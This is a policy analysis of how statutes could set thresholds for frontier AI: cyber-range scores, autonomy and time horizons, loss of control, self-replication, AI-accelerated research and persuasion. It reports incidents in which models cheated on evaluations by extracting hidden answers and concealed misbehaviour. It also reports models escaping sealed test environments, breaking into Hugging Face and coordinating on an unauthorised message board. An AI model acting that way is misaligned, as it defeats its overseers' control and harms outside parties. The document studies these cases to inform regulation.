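| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Yes | No | Not tested | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Probably not |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | Yes | Probably | No | Borderline |
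| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

A fixed score is the simplest kind of threshold, but it becomes outdated fastest. A threshold of 50% would have excluded OpenAI's best model in August 2025 and covered its successor three months later. By the following spring, the leading models scored close to 100% on the longest of AISI's tasks, so the threshold could no longer distinguish a model that solved exercises from one that took over networks. Raising it to 90% would have kept it useful for only a few more months.

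A legal threshold can remain valid after many models have crossed it. If a model that finishes The Last Ones is dangerous, ten such models are more dangerous, and the law should cover them all. A threshold is out of date when it no longer corresponds to a danger, perhaps because defences have improved or developers have trained their models on the test. It is then no longer useful for deciding which models need the strictest safeguards.

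Completing a named cyber range is a closer measure of the danger, because the model has to combine its abilities to finish. A threshold based on The Last Ones would have covered Mythos Preview from April 2026 and, soon afterwards, GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10 attempts. It would have singled out exceptional models for a few months at most. Zero Energy would have been a worse threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, yet two models did so the first time AISI used it. If a legislature had adopted Zero Energy that autumn as a threshold for future models, a model already on the market would have exceeded it.

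The statute would also have to say what counts as finishing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a range on each attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once is:

in 3 attempts: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

in 10 attempts: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

in 30 attempts: 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Whether a model passes depends on its token budget as much as on the number of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times what AISI allows for its time-horizon tasks. Under that smaller limit the model would probably have failed, and a law that used this test as its threshold would not have covered it. The result also depends on whether the model starts outside or inside the network. AISI plans to test both starting points and correct the router error, so "Zero Energy" will soon refer to a different test from the one that the Astra models passed.

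If the range is public, developers can train their models on it. A secret test avoids this, but developers then cannot check their own models in advance. The US executive order of June 2026 calls for a classified test of this kind.

The third line compares a model with free tools, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This baseline moves with the technology, so the wording never goes out of date, but the models it covers keep changing. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, according to Help Net Security. On that estimate, the line would have covered Mythos Preview from April 2026 until some time between August and October, and it would cover GPT-6 Astra until early 2027. After that, the law would no longer cover Astra, although it could still break into just as many networks.

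That is reasonable for some duties. Restricting access to Astra achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable model. But the reasons for reporting incidents, or for protecting companies from a model that attacks them unprompted, still apply. A legislature could set the baseline at the tools available on a fixed date, as OpenAI does for biology, so that every later model that outperformed those tools would stay covered.

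The choice of baseline can also decide the outcome. Epoch AI reports that sceptics argue GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. If the baseline included commercial models as well as free ones, Mythos Preview might have lost its advantage within weeks. Someone also has to keep measuring the baseline, whichever one is chosen. The British and American governments tested one open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and a law would need them to do the same for every strong release.

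Of the three, completing a range is the best basis for requiring safeguards, provided the law fixes the version, the starting position, the number of attempts and the token budget. An advantage over free tools is better for deciding when access restrictions can end. Both depend on testers being able to run dangerous experiments safely, which they cannot always do. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access.

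## Autonomy and loss of human control

A model that can break into networks is dangerous if a criminal uses it, and dangerous in a different way if it breaks in without being asked. Laws and company frameworks address this second danger with terms such as "autonomy" and "loss of control", which can mean several things.

Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks unaided. A model that rewrites a company's billing software over a weekend is highly autonomous but may be harmless. Self-replication is a model's ability to copy its own parameters to another computer and keep running there. Evading oversight means hiding activity from the people who monitor the model or bypassing their controls. A model with all three abilities could still lack the propensity to use them against its developer's wishes.

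The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It lists operating autonomously, self-replicating and evading oversight as capabilities, and "power-seeking" and "lawlessness" as propensities. It puts access to tools and the level of human oversight in a third group, because they depend on how people run the model.

A statute can name any of these, but some are easier to apply than others. Self-replication is the clearest, since a copy either runs on another computer or doesn't. The law would have to add "without authorisation", because an engineer may ask a model to install a second copy. The AI Kill Switch Act from the U.S. House of Representatives comes close by counting a system's unauthorised access to its own parameters as a loss-of-control scenario. A threshold for autonomy needs numbers, such as a task length and a success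 rate. Whether a model can evade oversight depends on how good the oversight is, so a model that gets past one monitor may be caught by another. A rule about propensity needs a rate and the conditions under which testers measure it.

### Oversight in American law, control in European law

*California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" to include cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", as well as a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The FRONTIER Act largely repeats both phrases and sets the same minimum harm.

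Loss of control is one of four risks that providers following the EU code must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code describes it as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The first American phrase is about whether anyone was supervising the model, while the European one is about whether anyone could have stopped it. Suppose a criminal tells an agent, a model with tools that let it act, to extort money from a hospital, and then leaves it unattended. The agent acts without meaningful oversight, but the criminal could shut it down at any time. Now suppose engineers monitor everything an agent does, but it restarts itself whenever they switch it off. They have oversight but have lost control. A statute needs wording for both cases, and SB 53 has it.

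"Meaningful" is hard to define. A person who approves 500 actions an hour has about seven seconds for each, and a court might not consider that supervision. "Loss of control" is also unclear. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of the term. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury but does not define the term. In a report for Apollo, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish degrees of loss of control. This would help drafters, because the duties that suit a model that ignores one instruction differ from those that suit a model nobody can shut down.

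### How METR builds a time horizon

Of these abilities, autonomy has the best-developed measure, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AISI has also applied the time horizon to cyber tasks.

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. The curve can be written as:

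chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success), and b describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with H = 4 hours and b = 0.7 has about an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore about one hour, so a statute has to specify the success rate as well as the task length.

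A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task. METR stresses that it does not measure how long an agent can act alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent with a short time horizon could run unattended for a month on easy jobs.

The horizon also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and METR found that agents do worse on messy ones. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks.

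### One model with three horizons

Suppose a law covers any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

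| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Whether the law covers Sol depends only on the scoring rule. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It thought Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, judging from other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

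The confidence intervals make a legal decision even harder. If a regulator had to prove that the horizon exceeded 40 hours, it would fail under the second rule, because the interval starts at 13 hours. If the developer had to prove that the horizon was below 40 hours, the result would be borderline even under the first rule.

The choice of rule also affects how soon the law would cover later models. In January, METR (2026) estimated the long-run doubling time of the horizon at 196 days. Going from 11.3 to 40 hours takes log₂(40 ÷ 11.3) ≈ 1.8 doublings, or about a year at that pace. Growth has been faster recently, so it might take less time.

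METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring useful work. But the more a model cheats, the lower its measured time horizon, so a law about control that used this rule could miss a model because it breaks rules. Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, since finding a hidden answer may take very little skill however long the honest solution takes. A statute would do better to count cheating as failure and require developers to report the cheating rate separately. That rate would also need fixed test conditions, because METR believes that prompts and task wording influence it.

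### Tests of self-replication

AISI has tested whether models can perform the steps of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and installing a copy of themselves on a new machine. The success rate of the best models rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

This is a large change, but the 60% figure is not a model's chance of spreading across the internet. AISI ran the tests in controlled environments, and completing separate steps is easier than completing the whole sequence. If self-replication took four independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). A real model could retry some steps, which would raise the figure, but real companies also check customers' identities and shut down suspicious accounts, which would lower it. The tests also measure only what a model can do when told to replicate, so they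 don't show whether it would do so unasked.

A legal threshold based on the complete sequence of steps would be better than one based on an average across them. It should also account for how the developer releases the model. A closed model must first obtain its own parameters, which its developer can guard against. An open-weight model may not have to complete this hardest step, because its parameters are already public.

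### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could hack. It had switched off filters that block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sealed environment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Nobody appears to have told them to. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

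An outside team later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, it reported that a different unreleased model had also escaped its sealed environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and that it went further than the challenge required. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI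 wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A cyber capability threshold would probably have covered Sol beforehand, since it scored very highly on short hacking exercises. The unreleased model is a harder case, because OpenAI was still running the test that would have shown whether it crossed the threshold. A law could deal with this by presuming that a successor to a covered model is also covered until tests show otherwise.

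But being covered by a law would not by itself have kept the models inside their test environment, even if the law's duties began before release. SB 53 already requires large developers to manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and to send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are useful to officials, but they do not secure a test environment.

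Evidence about Sol's propensities gave a better warning of this incident than its time horizon did. In its June evaluation, METR noted that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Taking a hidden answer from a test file is much like breaking into another company for the answers, though on a far smaller scale. METR had concentrated on capability because it thought this was the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It may still be right about catastrophes, since a less skilful model with the same tendencies would probably have stayed contained.

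Better containment might have stopped the attack, whatever the models' propensities. But OpenAI believed it had cut off internet access, and researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Capability thresholds therefore have a practical role before release, because the more capable a model may be, the more secure the developer's test environment should be.

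### Propensity as a legal trigger

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

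According to KQED, California's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking ability. They think it would be harder to prove deception and increased catastrophic risk. Like a duty to test only dangerous models, the reporting rule is circular, because an official may need the report to find out whether the developer had to make it.

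Arnold and Llerena would require reports of loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or weak security. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable, whether or not it causes harm. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in late June, would also require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

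A legislature could go further and set a threshold based on propensity, such as covering any model that leaves its assigned environment more than once in 10,000 jobs. If testers see no escapes in n jobs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A developer would therefore need around 30,000 jobs without an escape to show that its model was below the threshold. An automated test could run that many jobs, but the result would hold only for jobs and conditions like those in the test.

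A threshold based on propensity would also reward concealment. METR took some comfort from Sol's misbehaviour being fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to evade detection. To find out, outside investigators would need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's report on METR's recommendations. That is feasible after a serious incident but too much to do for every model, so propensity is better suited to reporting and investigation than to deciding which models a law covers.

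### Limiting how long agents act alone

A law could also regulate how much autonomy developers give their agents, regardless of what the models can do. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting the number of actions an agent may take before a person intervenes. He is mainly concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes. He argues that nobody can list in advance every situation that might lead to such outcomes, but developers can see and record what an agent does.

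Under the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. The developer would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences. An action limit has an advantage over a time horizon because the developer sets it and knows it before using the agent. The rule also applies to a small model whose abilities come mostly from long reasoning or a powerful harness.

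The evidence would be much harder to obtain than the rule suggests. With 100 permitted actions, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten actions, so testers could try only a tiny fraction. The length of a sequence is also a weak guide to its danger. An agent can read 10,000 files harmlessly, or delete a hospital's records in three steps. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct proxy for risk and suggests counting only actions with real effects outside the agent, but does not specify which actions qualify.

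Agents can also divide up the work. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the July attack. Split equally among 1,000 agents, that is about 17 each, which a limit of 20 per agent would allow. Osogami would add together the actions of agents that cooperate, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. OpenAI's agents cooperated on a message board that nobody had authorised, so OpenAI might not have known to add their actions together.

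Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. An agent that can escape a sealed environment might also get around its own counter, so it would be safer to run the counter in separate software. Human approval has limits as well. A person who had to approve every hundredth step of a 17,000-step job would be interrupted 170 times, and might well be approving steps without looking by the end.

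## Speeding up AI research and self-improvement

AI companies already run more agents than people could supervise step by step. In August 2026 about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Part of what they work on is the next generation of models. The worry is that AI could speed up AI research until safeguards and human oversight fall behind. The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for at least four things:

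- AI writes code, while engineers choose the tasks and review the results.
- AI runs experiments, from the design to the analysis.
- A company's models improve faster than before, partly because AI helps to build them.
- AI keeps accelerating progress even if the company adds no researchers and no computing power.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the last of these a self-sustaining acceleration and points out that people often confuse it with an ordinary feedback loop, in which a system's output helps to improve the system. Suppose a 10% improvement in a model helps researchers find a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. This is a feedback loop, but the gains add up to only 20%. If the 10% led to a further 12%, and that to 14.4%, the gains would keep growing. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee the second pattern, because each improvement could still be harder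 to find than the last.

### How this differs from weapons

Any harm from faster AI research would be indirect, whereas a model that helps someone make a pathogen contributes directly to harm. IFP, an American think tank, describes two indirect routes. Dangerous abilities could arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences, and people could lose track of what models are doing when they carry out the research. IFP adds, more speculatively, that a company whose internal models were far ahead of those on sale could gain a great deal of economic power.

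The developer is also the main user of a model's ability to speed up AI research, and uses it before any release. A filter can stop outsiders from getting help with a virus, but nobody expects Anthropic to stop its own engineers from using Claude. The duties therefore have to take other forms, such as monitoring the agents, protecting the models from theft, or moving computing power from capability research to safety research.

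The hardest problem for a drafter is that AI companies speed up AI research in the ordinary course of business, for example by building a better programming assistant or hiring good people. The AI Incident Reporting Act, the House bill from June 2026, would require a report on an internal model that, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The word "unprompted" keeps the clause from covering almost any good coding model, but it may also leave the clause covering very little, because agents at AI companies mostly work on assigned tasks. If an engineer tells an agent to improve a training method and it makes a breakthrough, the company could say that it had prompted the agent.

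### Three candidate thresholds

A legislature could base the threshold on whether AI can replace researchers, how much of the research it leads, or how fast progress has become. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy uses replacement and the speed of progress. Under the policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

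A threshold based on AI replacing human researchers is easy to picture, but AI would reach it late. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A law could set a lower threshold, such as the ability to do a junior engineer's work. But that job changes as AI takes over parts of it, so the law would need to list specific tasks from the job as it was in a given year.

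The share of research that AI leads is easier to track over time. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

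A company could raise or lower this figure without changing how the company works. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, so someone had to decide what counts as a task. Suppose a company counts 100 tasks equally and AI leads 26 of them. If the company splits each of those 26 into three, AI leads 78 out of 152, or 51%. A company that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could instead merge tasks that AI leads.

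The third candidate is the rate of progress. Anthropic also reaches its threshold if one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate, on these conditions:

- The comparison is with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
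- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling. Of the three measures, this one is the hardest to calculate but the closest to what people fear, since it concerns how fast new dangers arrive.

### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

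Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times figure as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

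Claude has also run a whole research project. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

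AI seems to be worst at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and had models suggest the next step. A Claude judge, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

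Controlled trials by outsiders show much smaller effects, though they involved open-source programmers rather than AI researchers. METR (2026) found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower in early 2025. When some of the same people took part again later, AI cut their time by an estimated 18%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the trial lost developers and tasks for which AI may help most. A trial can't measure how much AI helps people who refuse to work without it.

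### Why 52 times faster is not twice as fast

A company can report a 52-fold gain on one task while its research as a whole speeds up very little. Computer scientists call the principle Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the total. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and becomes ten times faster:

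1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56

Even if coding took no time at all, research would be only 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as fast. On this model, AI must accelerate more than half of the work to double the overall speed. If it makes that work ten times faster, the required share is 56%. If the kind of tuning in Anthropic's test takes up 5% of research time, making it 52 times faster speeds up research as a whole by about 5%.

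The overall speedup also rises faster as more of the work is accelerated. With the same tenfold gain, raising the accelerated share from 40% to 80% increases the overall speedup from 1.56 times to about 3.6 times. A regulator who saw only modest acceleration for several years could therefore be wrong to expect it to stay modest.

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. In practice they can use more of whatever has become cheap, for example by running twenty quick experiments to avoid a long argument about which one to run. A common formula in economics allows for this by multiplying the inputs together, each raised to the power of its share. A tenfold gain in coding with a share of 40% then gives:

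10^0.4 ≈ 2.5

So research could double in speed even if AI accelerated less than half of it. METR has published an economic argument by Thomas Kwa that merging eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. The truth probably lies between the two formulas, since extra code is of limited use when people cannot review it fast enough. Anthropic reports that human review is already a bottleneck.

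Anthropic says in its policy that doubling productivity is not the same as doubling progress. If half of a company's progress comes from more computing power and half from research, doubling the speed of research makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. People also tend to notice speed more than value. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

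### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

For most of 2026, Anthropic reported less than a doubling in the pace of AI research, including in its August risk report. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall estimate was that the pace of progress had about doubled, though it thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no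 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but was very unsure of that number too.

On a simple reading, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A statute that required AI by itself to double the pace would not yet apply. Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach because automation only has to account for a substantial part of the doubling.

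The result also depends on the baseline, and METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the ratio is 1.9, but it falls to about 1.6 if a more normal rate would have been 12. The cause of the acceleration also matters, because people can double the pace by inventing a new technique, without any automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which were a new technique of this kind.

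METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if compute stopped growing, and nobody has shown that it would.

Anthropic and METR were also unsure when the company reached its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times, according to Zinner, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold was still ahead.

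On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

| Possible threshold | Anthropic in autumn 2026 |
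|---|---|
| A model could replace all research staff | Not met; Mythos 5.2 did not seem close |
| AI leads at least half of the research | Not met; 26% in August |
| Observed progress has doubled | Too close to call; 1.9 times, interval 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The company observes or expects a doubling | Met, by Anthropic's own decision |

The system card and the prospectus can both be right, because the rate of progress is a property of a company's research as a whole, and no single model doubles it. A law that adopts this threshold should therefore apply it to developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would do for frontier regulation generally. If the law applied the threshold to each model separately, a company could double its rate of progress without ever having a covered model.

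A company that acts on what it expects can respond before benchmark scores reveal an acceleration, by which time the research behind them is over. Anthropic admits that it has in the past noticed a speed-up only afterwards. Expectation is a weak legal test, though, because the prospectus does not name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, so an outsider cannot check the forecast. A developer could also avoid the duties by keeping its forecasts low. A law could instead require developers to give a regulator their internal forecasts, and to report when one predicts a doubling within a year.

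### The objection that nobody can measure it

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal that companies evaluate their progress towards recursive self-improvement. She objects that there is no agreed way to measure this progress, and argues that a duty to monitor something the field cannot define binds nobody until a measurement exists. Under the proposal, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the method together with the companies whose progress it would measure.

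The evidence so far supports much of this, but much of it comes from Anthropic itself, which counted its own merged code, built its own index of automation and designed the 52-fold test. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of a benchmark index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He may be right, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's judgement on trust. No outsider has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

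Public data are also inconclusive. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies release, but METR had scores for newer ones. Infobae reports that Anthropic's own estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

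Outside review has still been useful. METR found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about risk. METR was equally sceptical of the informal polls in October, in which staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. A court would struggle to choose between estimates of 1.7 and 1.9, but an experienced reviewer can at least rule out an estimate of 12.

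### Disclosure before a threshold

A law can require companies to report indicators without deciding in advance which value is dangerous. Khan thinks transparency is the part of OpenAI's proposal that is most ready to enact, because companies already publish safety frameworks and reports that could serve as templates. The statute would have to specify what companies report, how often and to whom. She also proposes that someone rule on disputed redactions and that a regulator receive a complete copy in confidence. This would address McCandlish's concern about rivals while letting officials check the evidence.

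Researchers have proposed many indicators of AI R&D automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests metrics such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. The metrics are meant to show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether oversight can keep pace, which benchmarks do not reveal. IFP's list includes how often people review AI's work, how much computing goes to AI-designed experiments, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

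Anthropic released some figures of this kind in September. In a sample week in July, safety work received around 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. In August, the company's automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. Nobody can yet say whether 50 a week is enough, but a regulator would want to know if that figure stayed the same while the number of agents doubled.

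IFP would leave most of these metrics to voluntary disclosure and limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and documents describing how a model should behave. This keeps the burden low, but a company can stop publishing a voluntary figure as soon as it becomes embarrassing. The public learned from a prospectus for investors that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. A developer that isn't selling shares to the public would not have published a prospectus.

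Collecting data before anyone agrees on a test would also be useful, because a doubling is measured against an earlier rate. A legislature that waits may find that nobody kept consistent records from the years it needs. A short list of mandatory data, filed confidentially, would preserve that baseline. Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act goes in this direction, with disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

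### Models that nobody releases

The models in METR's study show why legal duties must begin before a model is released. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, and The Indian Express reports that internal models were behind the acceleration METR described. If duties began only at release, the law would never apply to a model that finished training in July, helped build its successor from August to December, and was then retired without ever reaching a customer.

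SB 53 and the RAISE Act already cover developers' internal use of models through the safety frameworks they require, but IFP notes that neither requires disclosures specific to automated research. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally, and incident reports to state whether internal use was involved.

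Duties to notify the government and keep records can be based on budget or planned compute, so they can start before training. Duties that depend on a capability test would most naturally start just before the company begins using the model. But "first internal use" is too vague for a statute, because engineers try out partly trained versions all the time. A clearer marker would be the first time a company lets a model change the code, data or parameters of another frontier model. The company has to grant that permission deliberately, and an inspector could find the date in its access logs.

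## Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the most disputed of the dangerous capabilities because changing someone's mind, unlike causing an epidemic or hacking a power grid, may or may not be harmful. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a version of it to its framework in September 2025, and the EU's code of practice tells developers to assess it. The American bills mostly leave it out.

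### Three overlapping terms

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. Deception is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them.

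Suppose a company uses a chatbot to get a widower to move his savings into a fund. If the chatbot sets out the fees, past returns and risk of loss, that is rational persuasion. If it keeps telling him how ashamed his late wife would be of his caution, that is manipulation, even if she would have been. If it tells him the fund closes tonight when it doesn't, that is deception. The chatbot could also deceive him without saying anything false, by listing only the fund's three good years.

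A law that covered any model able to change people's minds would cover models used to teach evolution, sell shoes or draft campaign leaflets. Raising the threshold would not help much, because a model that is very good at teaching might exceed it while a model that is mediocre at fraud stayed below it.

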